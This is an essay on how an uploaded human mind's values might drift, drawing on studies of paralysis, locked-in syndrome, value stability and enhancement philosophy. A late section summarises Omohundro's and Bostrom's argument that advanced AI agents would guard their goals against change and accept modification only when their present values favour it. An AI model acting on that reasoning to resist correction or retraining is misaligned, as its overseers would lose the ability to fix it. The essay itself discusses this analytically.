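William James proposed that emotions are feelings of bodily change, which implies that people with severe spinal injuries should have weaker emotions. The psychologist George Hohmann, who was paralysed himself, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries for a study published in 1966. Many reported less intense fear and anger than before, especially those with injuries high in the spine, which block feeling from more of the body. One man still shouted when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him, but he described what he felt as "a mental kind of anger", without its former heat.

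This man seems to have kept both his judgement that injustice was wrong and a practical reason to protest. A single interview cannot show how long his behaviour would have lasted without the feeling. Hohmann also relied on his subjects' memories of their emotions before the injury, possibly years earlier, and they had aged since then. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions. Later studies disagree too, and some find no clear change, according to the discussion in *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*.

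The changes researchers do find are fairly specific. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues in which people with complete spinal cord injuries recognised emotions in faces as well as healthy people did, but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites a 2019 study by Guadagni and colleagues, who found that people with these injuries tended to work out what others were feeling instead of sharing the feeling. An upload that did the same could still help a frightened child, as a calm doctor can, if it remained motivated to do so.

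The paper on breathing adds a possibility that the interviews would miss. It found that brain rhythms driven by breathing helped mice stay frozen with fear but did not help start the freezing. If human fear works similarly, an upload that did not breathe might become frightened normally but calm down too soon; a parent's alarm, for example, might fade before they phoned the hospital.

Paralysed people still receive some bodily signals, so these findings are more useful for judging a mediocre simulated body, in which only some signals are missing, than for judging a mind with no body at all.

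### How people adapt to paralysis

Many able-bodied people think they would rather die than live with paralysed legs, yet most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) uses this to argue that people who have lived a certain kind of life are usually better judges of it than people who have not. Bostrom cites Peter Ubel and colleagues (2003), who found similar gaps between patients' and healthy people's views of life with many chronic conditions. Laura Damschroder and colleagues (2005) traced the gap to people failing to foresee how much patients adapt.

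Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme test. Damage to the brainstem leaves a person awake and able to think but almost completely paralysed, so many can communicate only by moving their eyes. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises a survey of 65 people with the condition, which Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published in 2011. Seventy-two percent said they were happy and 82 percent were satisfied with their personal relationships, but only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Bruno's team had approached 168 members of a French patients' association, so the happiest may have been more willing to answer.

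This contentment can last. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. For nearly three quarters of them, quality of life had stayed the same or improved, and the severity of their disability in 2007 did not predict how they felt six years later. The comparison excludes patients who died between the two surveys. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that carers and relatives expect patients' lives to be worse than patients say they are, so even people who see a patient every day can misjudge how the patient feels.

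A person considering becoming an upload should therefore be wary of their own horror at the idea. But the same evidence makes an upload's contentment less informative. In 1999 the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described how illness can change what patients mean when they rate their lives, which they called response shift. A patient may lower the standard for a good day, or decide that a career matters less than conversation. The second change is value drift, and a happiness questionnaire would record it as successful adaptation.

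In Bruno's survey, 58 percent of patients did not want doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped, although 72 percent called themselves happy. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30 percent must have given both answers. People can enjoy their lives without wanting to prolong them in all circumstances, and many elderly people without this condition feel the same way. Asking an upload only whether it was happy would therefore reveal little about what it valued.

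Most people with locked-in syndrome keep bodily sensation. They feel hunger, pain and a hand on their arm, but cannot act on what they feel. An upload with a capable robot body would be in nearly the opposite position, able to move but without signals such as hunger. Locked-in patients are therefore good evidence that people can still care about others after losing almost all control of their bodies, but weak evidence about the effects of losing the body's signals.

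### How stable values are in ordinary adult life

People's values also change without any injury or drug. Psychologists often measure them using Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes power, achievement, security and benevolence. Participants rate how important each is to them as a guiding principle. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their values highly stable. Someone who cared more than most about security at the start generally still did at the end.

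This kind of stability means that people keep their positions relative to one another. If a whole country grew more anxious about security after a war, everyone's values could shift while their ranks stayed the same. Researchers therefore need to measure average levels too, though averages can stay steady while individuals move in opposite directions. Three years is also a short part of an adult life, let alone the life of an upload.

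Large changes of circumstance can change people's values, though not always permanently. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues questioned Ingrian Finns, a Finnish minority in Russia, before and after they emigrated to Finland. Some of their values shifted after the move, then partly shifted back. Emigration is a reasonable comparison for uploading because it changes a person's surroundings, work and neighbours at once without directly altering the brain. But emigrants can still visit home and will age much as their neighbours do, and either could help restore their old values.

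### Predicting one's own change

People seem to underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much these would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than slightly younger people predicted. The researchers called this the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think they had just become the person they would remain. On average, participants would pay $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today.

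The study compares some people's memories with other people's predictions, so either could be wrong. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, for instance because they like to think they have improved. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues partly checked this against an American panel study that had questioned the same adults twice, about ten years apart. The measured change was closer to what people remembered than to what others predicted. The researchers had no such check for values, which matter most here.

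*Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* offers a different explanation of the result. Its participants, aged 18 to 40, thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected neither trait to change over the next ten. Both beliefs roughly match how the average person changes at those ages. At least for these traits, people may be guessing sensibly from what they know about growing up.

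Comparing people's current ratings of their values with their predicted ratings can also understate how much change they expect. Suppose a woman knows her concern for achievement will probably change, but not whether it will rise or fall. Her best guess for ten years from now may be today's rating, which looks like a prediction of no change. Asking people directly how much change they expect avoids this problem. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* includes such a question about values, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much".

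People also underestimate how much other people's personalities change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. They rated personality as changing less than almost all the other characteristics. In data on 166,971 people from four countries, average personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. The study covered traits, not values, and the participants were predicting other people's lives. But someone who thinks personality hardly changes in anyone will probably underestimate how much their own could change as an upload.

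### How the cases compare

Desires with a specific bodily cause changed most readily. Semaglutide weakened craving within weeks, and suppressing testosterone eliminated many men's interest in sex. Spinal injuries may have reduced the strength of some emotions. People in all these groups appear to have kept their concern for others, and the men appear to have wanted their lost desire back. This fits the view that a person can lose an appetite and keep most of their character, but researchers measured drinks, cravings and libido carefully and hardly ever asked about people's deeper commitments. The studies that did ask about values followed people whose drives were intact.

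People overestimated how miserable disability would make them, and probably underestimated how much their own tastes and personalities would change. Both mistakes could come from imagining themselves unchanged in a new situation. A man who imagines being paralysed pictures his present self, who loves football, stuck in a chair, rather than someone who has come to care more about chess. Picturing his present self as an upload would mislead him in the same way, and there would be no earlier uploads for him to ask.

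Researchers could narrow the largest gap in this evidence fairly cheaply by giving Schwartz's questionnaire to people about to start semaglutide or testosterone suppression, asking them to predict how they will answer in a year, and then testing them again. Questioning a spouse or close friend would also help, since people may not notice that their own affections have cooled.

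## How greater intelligence, memory and new experience could change values

The people in these studies lost a drive, a sensation or the use of their limbs. Nobody has gained intelligence or memory far beyond the human range, so predictions about how such gains would change a person's values rest more on argument than on evidence. Greater ability could upset the balance among the parts of an upload's brain. It could also let the upload see that its reasons for caring about something were bad, or have new experiences that made the old ones seem dull.

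### Parts of the brain that depend on one another

In "Growing Up Is Hard" (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a human brain is difficult to upgrade because evolution adapted each part to work with the other parts as they are. For example, someone might try to increase a person's intelligence by enlarging the frontal cortex, which is larger in humans than in chimpanzees. Enlarging it would also strengthen its signals relative to those from the rest of the brain. That could change what the person notices, fears and enjoys, even if nobody intended it to.

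Yudkowsky pointed to psychosis as a sign that brains tolerate little disturbance. Drugs, a tumour or lack of sleep can bring it on, and the main theories at the time traced it to a modest imbalance in the brain's signalling chemicals. Brains evolved to withstand common mishaps, such as the loss of a neuron, but not a doubling of the frontal cortex. He expected each further change to be riskier than the last, because the brain would already be working outside the conditions it evolved to handle.

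Madness would be easy to notice, but Yudkowsky also warned that a person's goals might shift gradually as their emotional balance changed, and that they might not notice. This is plausible because people check their values largely by how they feel about things. Suppose an uploaded woman enlarges the brain regions she uses for planning, and afterwards feels slightly more impatient when her brother calls to chat. She will probably think he has become tedious, rather than suspect that her own feelings have changed.

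One reader of the essay reported that the antidepressant Lexapro had greatly improved their mood and energy but had also led to a lot of pointless arguments. Someone less introspective might never have connected the arguments with the drug. A single recollection is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a side effect can feel like one's own opinion.

Another reader objected that everyone's goals shift gradually anyway, and that people are usually pleased because the new goals are better by their new standards. But this argument would justify any change that altered a person's standards along with their goals. A later reply pointed out that someone who deleted their own intelligence would not regret it either.

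The brain may be tougher than Yudkowsky allowed. People often recover abilities after a brain injury as other regions take over. One reader suggested enlarging the frontal cortex slightly, then waiting a few years for the rest of the brain to adapt. That might well prevent madness, but it would do less to preserve values, because the brain adapts by forming new connections, and nothing in the process favours the ones that would keep the woman fond of her brother.

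### Williams syndrome as an example

Yudkowsky's main example was Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. People with it are extremely sociable, and as children they show little fear of strangers. They often talk fluently but struggle with arithmetic and simple puzzles about shapes. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Yudkowsky explained this by the relative size of brain regions. The back of the cerebral cortex is smaller than usual but the frontal lobes are not, so frontal signals, including those that direct attention to other people, dominate more than they should. If this is right, an upload that enlarged its frontal lobes to plan better might also become much more sociable.

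Two readers gave reasons to doubt the explanation. One suggested that people with the syndrome become good at talking because it is the only mental skill they can practise with much success, but conceded that practice would not explain a child's lack of fear. The other pointed out that the language of people with the syndrome is less exceptional than it sounds, since linguists find characteristic grammatical errors in it.

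The genetics also make the syndrome a poor test of relative size. According to Scientific American (1997), it results from the loss of a tiny piece of one copy of chromosome 7, which can contain 15 or more genes. Losing them could affect the brain's chemistry and wiring in many ways besides shrinking part of it. Bownds (2007) describes a more specific fault, in a pathway from the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, to the amygdala, which is involved in fear. This pathway normally signals that a face is angry or dangerous. In people with Williams syndrome, it is inactive for faces but works normally for snakes, sharks and car crashes. On this account, they approach strangers because a frontal signal is missing, which is nearly the opposite of Deacon's explanation.

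Both accounts support Yudkowsky's broader claim that a physical difference in the brain can alter what someone cares about. But if the cause is a missing signal, the syndrome is weak evidence about what enlarging a region would do. A child with Williams syndrome has also had an unusual brain since before birth, with all its parts developing together, whereas an upload would be adding tissue, or the software equivalent, to a fully developed adult brain.

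### Why evolution did not give people better memories

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) proposed judging an enhancement to a system that nobody fully understands by asking why, if it would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved that way. The enhancement passes the test if there is a plausible reason why evolution would have failed to produce it even though people would benefit from it now. Conditions may have changed, so that a compromise that suited hunter-gatherers no longer makes sense. Evolution may have been unable to produce the trait. Or the trait may be good for people but not help them leave descendants, as with contraception. If nobody can find such a reason, the enhancement may well have a hidden drawback.

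A better long-term memory is a useful case for the test because only some of the possible reasons humans did not evolve one apply to software. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) note in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* that the brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and 60 percent in a newborn. If a better memory needed more brain tissue, it would have required more food when food was often scarce. It would also have required a bigger head at birth, and the birth canal limited head size. An upload has no skull and can run on electricity instead of food. If energy and head size were the only obstacles, more memory would easily pass the test for an upload.

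Evolution's other limits are less useful for answering the test. Evolution is slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it, or roughly 230,000 years for humans. Evolution also cannot make silicon chips, but Bostrom and colleagues caution that a new material does not answer the test if evolution could have got the same result by another route. Some people naturally remember more than others, so evolution could presumably have favoured better memories without silicon.

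Forgetting may also be useful. Bostrom and colleagues mention the "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Jill Price, an American whose case researchers described in 2006, can recall what she did on almost any day since her teens and has called this ability a burden. If forgetting helps people forgive or recover from grief, it would help an upload in the same way. An upload with a perfect memory might stay hurt by a friend's remark for forty years, because it would remember the remark as sharply as on the day it heard it. Its values would not have changed at first, but decades of resentment could easily end the friendship.

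Both explanations may be partly true. Bostrom and colleagues accept that one good reason why evolution did not improve memory does not rule out a second, more worrying one. Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan (2011) criticized the test for wrongly assuming, as they saw it, that evolution makes organisms close to optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the test is meant to find the ways in which evolution falls short, and that anyone who overrates evolution will merely be too cautious.

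That reply seems right about safety, but the test is much less useful to someone who wants to keep their values. Bostrom and colleagues consider a drug that makes people more compassionate. Hunter-gatherers who were too compassionate might have spared enemies who later came back, or failed to make their threats believable. This could explain why people did not evolve to be kinder, so the drug passes the test, even though its purpose is to change what people care about.

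Software also allows a kind of enhancement that would avoid Yudkowsky's worry about balance. One reader of his essay suggested speeding up every part of the brain equally, so that no region gained influence over the others. Evolution could not make neurons much faster, so the fact that it didn't is no evidence that faster neurons would be harmful. Another reader replied that the brain also uses neurons to keep time, so a faster brain might have trouble learning from a world that had not sped up. A virtual world could run faster to match, but people outside it would still seem slow. To an upload running a hundred times faster than a human brain, a ten-second pause in a conversation would last almost 17 minutes, and a daughter who visited every Sunday would seem to come about once every two years. Even if the upload's brain stayed balanced, it could lose touch with its family.

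### When better reasoning overturns a value

Greater intelligence could change a person's values without changing their emotional balance, because they might realize that they had poor reasons for those values. In a story by Bostrom, someone who gradually becomes posthuman is astonished early on by how many beliefs they have held without ever considering the evidence. Some of those beliefs will have supported values. A man who thinks poor people are lazy may not care whether anyone helps them. If he learns that many of them work longer hours than he does, he may start to care, and most people would say his values had improved.

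Some philosophers would go further and define value in terms of such improvements. On one theory that Bostrom discusses, something is valuable for a person if and only if they would value it if they were perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. If this theory is right, a more intelligent upload would be better able to discover what was valuable for it. However, enhancement would make it only somewhat more rational, and incomplete reasoning can do harm. For example, a student who has just learned that moral codes differ between societies may conclude that nothing is really wrong, and hold that view for several years before reconsidering it.

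Reasoning can also destroy a value without replacing it. Suppose a woman has spent her life trying to do what God wants and then comes to believe there is no God. She may discover that she also cared about the people she was helping, and carry on. But if she cared only about obeying God, she has nothing left to care about. An upload that could examine its own mind in detail might lose values that more people hold in the same way. It might conclude that nobody has the kind of free will that would make wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and stop wanting them to suffer. It is debatable whether that would be a loss.

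Thomas Nagel argued in "The Absurd" (1971) that people can step back from any of their concerns and see it as arbitrary. A mouse cannot do this because it cannot see that it is only a mouse. A posthuman might step back much further than people can, and more often. Nagel did not think this need lead to despair, since if nothing matters, that doesn't matter either. Most people go on with their lives after such thoughts, perhaps partly because bodily needs distract them. When philosophical doubts made David Hume miserable, he found that dinner and a game of backgammon cured him. An upload that could concentrate indefinitely and never needed to eat might find such doubts harder to escape.

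Many values probably depend too little on arguments for a better argument to change them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people who condemned a harmless but taboo act often still condemned it after an interviewer had answered every reason they gave. Similarly, a father may love his own children more than other people's without being able to explain why he should.

People can also use intelligence to defend what they already think. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) asked Americans to interpret a table of figures, and told some of them that it was about gun control. Among those people, the ones who were best with numbers disagreed the most along political lines. Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. If the effect is real, a more intelligent upload might get better at defending its old values, including the ones that ought to change.

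### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

Reasoning cannot supply an experience that someone has never had. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on transformative experience, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all become vampires and love their new lives, but they say no human could understand what it is like. The person can find out only by becoming a vampire, and has reason to distrust the friends' advice because they now have vampires' preferences.

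Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned any other way. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, does this for someone who has never eaten it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes who a person is, for instance by replacing their deepest preferences. Choosing whether to have an experience is especially hard when it does both. Paul's examples are having a first child and, for someone born deaf, getting a cochlear implant.

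Such choices are a problem for decision theory, which usually tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, which is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50, on average. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire cannot do this calculation because they don't know what being a vampire would be worth to them.

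According to Bykvist's (2015) review of *Transformative Experience*, Paul argues that a person can rationally choose a transformative experience only if they value discovering what it is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. An upload could therefore rationally choose enhancement only out of something like curiosity about who it would become, which is a strange reason if it most wants to keep caring about the same things.

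Villiger (2024) notes that many philosophers have tried to answer Paul. Some deny that people know so little beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elizabeth Harman's view that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent, and Amy Kind's view that someone with a good imagination can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. These replies are convincing for small enhancements, because anyone who has slept badly for a week and then slept well knows a little about what it is like to think more clearly. They are much less convincing for an emotion that no human has ever felt.

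Another reply compares enhancement to looking into a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside enjoys the experience, though nobody can describe it, so it seems reasonable to look. Similarly, if every enhanced upload said it was glad to have been enhanced, that might seem a good reason to be enhanced too. But enhancement might change what people enjoy, which looking into a box does not. The uploads would then be reporting that enhancement suited the people they had become.

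To take such changes into account, Richard Pettigrew proposes that people weigh the preferences of their past, present and future selves against one another. Suppose a man rates an ordinary life at 7 out of 10 and would always do so. He rates an enhanced life at only 3, because he would drift away from his friends, but expects to rate it at 9 once enhanced. If his present and future selves count equally, the enhanced life scores 6 and he should stay as he is. If his present self gets less than a third of the weight, he should choose enhancement. The method does not specify the weights, and if every year of his life counts equally, a thousand years as a posthuman will almost entirely outweigh what he wants now. He also has to assume that a 9 from his enhanced self means the same as a 9 from him now.

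### When old attachments stop seeming worthwhile

Even someone who knew exactly what an enhanced life was like might refuse it if it would make them stop caring about what they now love. The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the term "transformative change" for a change in someone's abilities that both causes and justifies a broad revaluation of their experiences, beliefs and achievements. A drug that made a chess player despise chess would cause a revaluation but not justify it. But a player who became able to calculate any game to its end might be right to think his old victories were unimpressive.

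In "Human Enhancement and the Story of Job", Agar and McDonald (2017) argue that too much enhancement threatens people's relationships with other human beings, and that this gives almost everyone a compelling reason to reject it. In the Bible, Job loses his livestock and his ten children when God allows Satan to test him. God later gives him twice as many animals and ten more children. The new animals may make up for the old ones, but hardly anyone would say the same of the children. An upload might likewise replace its old friends with enhanced ones who suited it better, but unlike Job, it might not grieve for those it had lost. Agar also argues from autobiographical memory that radical enhancement could threaten a person's survival, but losing these relationships would matter even if the person survived.

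Some evidence suggests that a great change for the better can spoil ordinary pleasures. In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman reported that 22 lottery winners got less enjoyment than other people from everyday things like talking with a friend or eating breakfast. The study was small, and nobody had questioned the winners before they won. By contrast, Bostrom says that people who have learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs and birdsong.

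The difference may be that someone who loves Schoenberg still hears music with ordinary human abilities. Being able to follow a difficult piece does not make a simple tune more predictable. An upload that could work out the whole structure of a folk song from its first few notes might have no reason to listen to the rest.

Bostrom's story about becoming posthuman also contains an example of what worries Agar and McDonald. The enhanced person feels warmer towards the people they love. But they stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with their old friends, and find new friends who can discuss things that now seem more important. They start campaigning for political prisoners with some of these new friends. Bostrom presents this as an obvious improvement, and it presumably is one for the prisoners, but the old friends have lost someone. All this happens while the person's abilities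 are within the normal human range. By the age of 170, the person and other posthumans are sharing thoughts and feelings that no unenhanced human could have.

### Wanting more of an ability

The best reply to these worries is that people who have more of an ability are usually glad of it. Bostrom observes that they also tend to want still more. Someone with a gift for music, for example, is likely to work harder at it than someone with no ear for it. This could be partly because a slightly better virtuoso earns more money and fame, so to remove those motives he imagines people confined alone for life with books, instruments and paints. He still expects the most gifted to work at least as hard as the others at improving. Unlike an extra $100, which means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, extra musical ability does not seem to mean less to someone who already has a lot of it. If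 gains in ability remain worth having up to the human limit, it would be odd if they stopped being worth having exactly there.

Bostrom bases this on his own observations and anecdotes. He acknowledges that some people may be good at music because they already had an unusually strong desire to be, in which case their wanting more musical ability is weak evidence of its value.

A growing desire for an ability is itself a change in values, which is a further difficulty for someone worried about value drift. A violinist who wants more from music every year may have less time for her family each year. She may say truthfully that she has no regrets. That is good evidence that playing the violin well is worth a great deal, but it does not show that when she began, she would have agreed to give up that time with her family.

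### The comparison with growing up

Bostrom also compares becoming posthuman with growing up. An adult is vastly more intelligent than a baby and has very different emotions, yet nobody thinks growing up is bad for a baby. He argues that if people normally developed posthuman abilities, we would consider it a misfortune to miss out on them, as we now do when a child fails to develop adult abilities. He thinks the route matters, and lists seven conditions that would help preserve a person's identity, but he sees no reason to hold technological change to a stricter standard than migration, a change of career or a religious conversion.

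The comparison with growing up is a good argument that it isn't always bad for people to stop caring about something they love. A six-year-old might be horrified to learn that he will one day give away his toy train without minding, but that is a poor reason not to grow up. Children also find it hard to understand why adults make so much fuss about romantic love. Adults may be just as unable to appreciate emotions that only a posthuman could feel.

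Growing up has some support from both sides of the change, since most children look forward to it and adults approve of it. The adults' approval alone might be no more reliable than the vampires'.

The comparison with growing up is weaker for commitments. A six-year-old has made few promises, and his strongest attachment, to his parents, usually survives his growing up. An adult may have spent thirty years on a marriage or a cause, and may have people who rely on him. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for someone if it meant breaking a commitment central to their life, but he thinks most people have no commitments that a posthuman could not keep. Agar and McDonald think almost everyone has relationships that too much enhancement could destroy. Much of this disagreement is about whether a posthuman could stay close to ordinary people. Children rarely face this problem because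 their friends grow up at about the same rate, whereas an upload enhanced alone would develop beyond all its friends.

Growing up is also much better tested than becoming posthuman. Billions of human brains have developed from infancy to adulthood, and natural selection has removed many of the ways this could go wrong. Parents can tell a worried child roughly what she will be like at thirty because they have been thirty themselves, but nobody could do this for the first posthuman.

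It is hard to predict how even a much longer life alone would change someone. Bostrom wonders elsewhere what Beethoven and Goethe would be like if they were still alive. He thinks they might have kept growing as artists, or become rigid and grumpy and talked only about the achievements of their youth. Goethe is hard to predict even though he lived to 82 and his letters and conversations fill many volumes. The fact that children usually turn out well is therefore not much help in predicting the values of an upload far more intelligent than any human.

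## Self-editing, self-protection and competition among copies

Goethe could not adjust his own ambition, but an upload's desires would be data that it could read and perhaps alter. It would be tempted to make life more pleasant by changing what it wants, but it would also have a reason to prevent its wants from ever changing. Competition would add a third pressure because uploads would be easy to copy. The values of those that copied themselves most could become the most common, even if no upload changed its own values.

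### Feeling slightly better, again and again

In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Kaj Sotala describes how small edits to one's own mood could lead to a state one had not wanted. He imagines a person who dislikes the idea of permanent bliss but, on a bad day, raises their usual mood slightly and leaves it there. Bliss then seems less objectionable, so they raise their mood again. Eventually they are perfectly satisfied and do little except what keeps them alive.

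A person who edits their own mood in small steps never has to choose between their original life and permanent bliss. Suppose a woman can set her usual mood anywhere from 0 to 100 and starts at 50. The idea of 100 horrifies her because she would no longer worry when her son was late home, but 55 seems harmless. At 55 she worries a little less, and she also minds a little less about not worrying, so 60 seems as harmless as 55 did. If every increase has this effect, she could reach 100 without taking a step that seemed large.

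Sotala says the woman would continue because she would envy people who are never unhappy and because the option would always be there. Envy seems a weak reason, since it is unpleasant and should fade as her mood improves. The constant availability of the edit is more worrying. If she had a one in a thousand chance of giving in on any given day, she would have about a 97 percent chance of giving in at least once in ten years. But a happier woman would have fewer bad days, so the second edit might take much longer than the first. She would stop if her wish to feel better faded faster than her objection to feeling perfect.

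Permanent good cheer seems compatible with caring about other people. Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, has a rare mutation that leaves her with almost no pain, fear or anxiety. She scored zero on doctors' questionnaires for anxiety and depression, yet she had brought up a family and worked for years. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a much worse outcome. Doctors had put an electrode in a woman's brain to relieve chronic pain, and it also gave her sexual pleasure. She came to use it all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. At times she begged others to keep the control away from her, then demanded it back.

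Unlike Cameron, the woman with the electrode could turn up her mood with a dial. An upload able to edit itself could also turn up its mood. Not everyone would misuse this ability. In an American survey from the early 1990s, only about a quarter of the people who had ever taken heroin had become dependent on it. But an edit could be much stronger than heroin and much easier to get.

Caring about something other than one's own feelings would help. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess-playing robot that keeps an internal count of its wins. If its goal is to maximize the count, it can change the number and never play again, but if its goal is to win games, changing the number achieves nothing. A mother whose goal is her son's safety is like the robot whose goal is to win, since feeling calm does not make him any safer. She would refuse an edit that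 she expected to make her neglect him. But moving from 50 to 55 gives her no reason to expect neglect, even though worry is one of the ways she notices that he needs help.

Another safeguard would be to make edits expire. Windows XP restored the old screen resolution after a few seconds unless the user confirmed the new one, in case the new setting had made the screen unreadable. A participant in an online discussion suggested treating self-modification the same way. If each increase in mood wore off after a month, the woman would always be back at 50, with her worries intact, when she decided about the next one.

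She might still go back to 55, because 50 would now feel like a loss. People seem to favour whatever condition they are used to. Most say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a happy but illusory life. But when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, about half said they would stay.

She could also use a moment of resolve to block all further edits to her mood. That single decision would prevent the slide that one bad decision could start, but it would leave her mood permanently at whatever level seemed right to her that day.

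### An agent's reason to protect its goals

An upload might want to protect its goals as well as its mood. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would guard its goals against change, whatever those goals were. His argument applies to any agent that chooses its actions by their expected results. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

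The argument gives a simple decision rule. Accept a change to your terminal values only if you expect it to lead to a better future, as judged by the values you have now. If U measures how good a future is by your present values, accept the change only when

E(U | change) > E(U | no change)

where E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The new values do not count as a standard on either side. It makes no difference how pleased the changed agent would be with itself, unless the present agent cares about that.

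Suppose an uploaded nurse wants as many patients as possible to recover. She expects to save 1,000 people over the next century if she stays as she is, but only 200 if a technician makes her care mainly about music. Given that goal, she should refuse, even if she would be happier as a musician. But if a rich music lover offered to pay for treatment that would save another 5,000 people in return for the change, the same reasoning would lead her to accept. She has reason to protect her values only because keeping them is usually the best way to fulfil them.

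Omohundro and Bostrom describe exceptions of this kind. To deter attacks, an agent might give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so would harm it, and show others that it has done this. It might also make keeping its agreements a terminal value so that others would trust it. An upload whose motives an employer could inspect might face real pressure to make such edits. To get a job, for example, it might give itself a sincere desire to work overtime.

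### Whether people would follow the rule

Omohundro expects an agent to study itself closely and write down its goals clearly before it changes anything. That would be hard for an uploaded human. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggests this may be because they do not know exactly what their values are. Someone who listed their values would probably omit those they had never needed to put into words.

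People also make choices they expect to change their values. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which includes the change. Either explanation may be right, but both make the rule less informative, because if a wish to change counts among a person's present values, the rule can permit almost any change the person wants.

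Conflicting desires cause a more serious difficulty. Omohundro describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. He expects a self-improving agent to remove such inconsistencies. Suppose a man prefers seeing friends to working, working to being alone, and being alone to seeing friends. He can make his preferences consistent by reversing any one of them, but he will become a socializer, a workaholic or a recluse depending on which he reverses. He cannot use the rule to choose, because he would be judging the results by the same preferences that conflict.

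Bostrom points out that people lose little by keeping inconsistent values if they are unlikely to meet anyone able to exploit the inconsistencies. An upload could therefore leave most of the conflicts among its values alone and protect only the few values it was sure of. Parents seem to treat their love for their children this way. Hardly any would take a pill that stopped them loving a child, even if they believed they would be glad afterwards.

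### Armstrong's prediction

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, predicted on LessWrong that people will stabilise their values once they can fine-tune them. He thinks they will do so partly to protect themselves from AI systems, which may become very good at manipulating what people want. Longer lives would give them another reason, because values that change at random for long enough may eventually reach a state that prevents further change, as permanent bliss might. Leaving values free to drift would therefore not keep them open to change forever.

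Armstrong expects this to transform growing up. Because people's values would stay the same, they would mark the stages of life by their knowledge, possessions or position. Many children might refuse to go through adolescence, and parents could fix their children's values. He also sees benefits, since people who knew they could never convert one another would have no reason to preach to or shame one another.

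One reader asked what Armstrong meant by values. A child who wants as much ice cream as possible may become an adult who wants to read books. But both may want to have fun, in which case only the means have changed. If most changes are like this, there is less value drift to prevent than people think.

Another reader objected that values ought to change as people learn, and that it would be terrible to be the same at 200 as at 100. Someone replied that learning new information is different from changing values. Becoming a parent, for instance, can show people the point of things that once seemed useless. But they conceded that people mix information and values in complicated ways. This makes it hard to hold one constant without the other. If a woman's love for her father were locked in place, she would have to keep loving him even if she learned that he had been cruel to her brother for years.

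A third reader did not want to get stuck repeating himself, so he wanted his values to change naturally, though not through secret hypnosis. Someone replied that he would still have a reason to resist change, because his future self would do less for what he cares about now, and that change would be a good choice only if he valued it more than what he would lose. That is correct, but some people may value change that much. The reply also suggests that drift matters more to an upload that can do a lot for what it values than to someone who can do little.

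One participant asked at what age a person should settle down "like a sea squirt on the landscape of values". A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. The question raises a problem for Armstrong's prediction because of the end of history illusion, in which people believe they have finished changing. Many people under this illusion might fix their values as soon as they could, and a ten-year-old might do so before learning why adults value romance.

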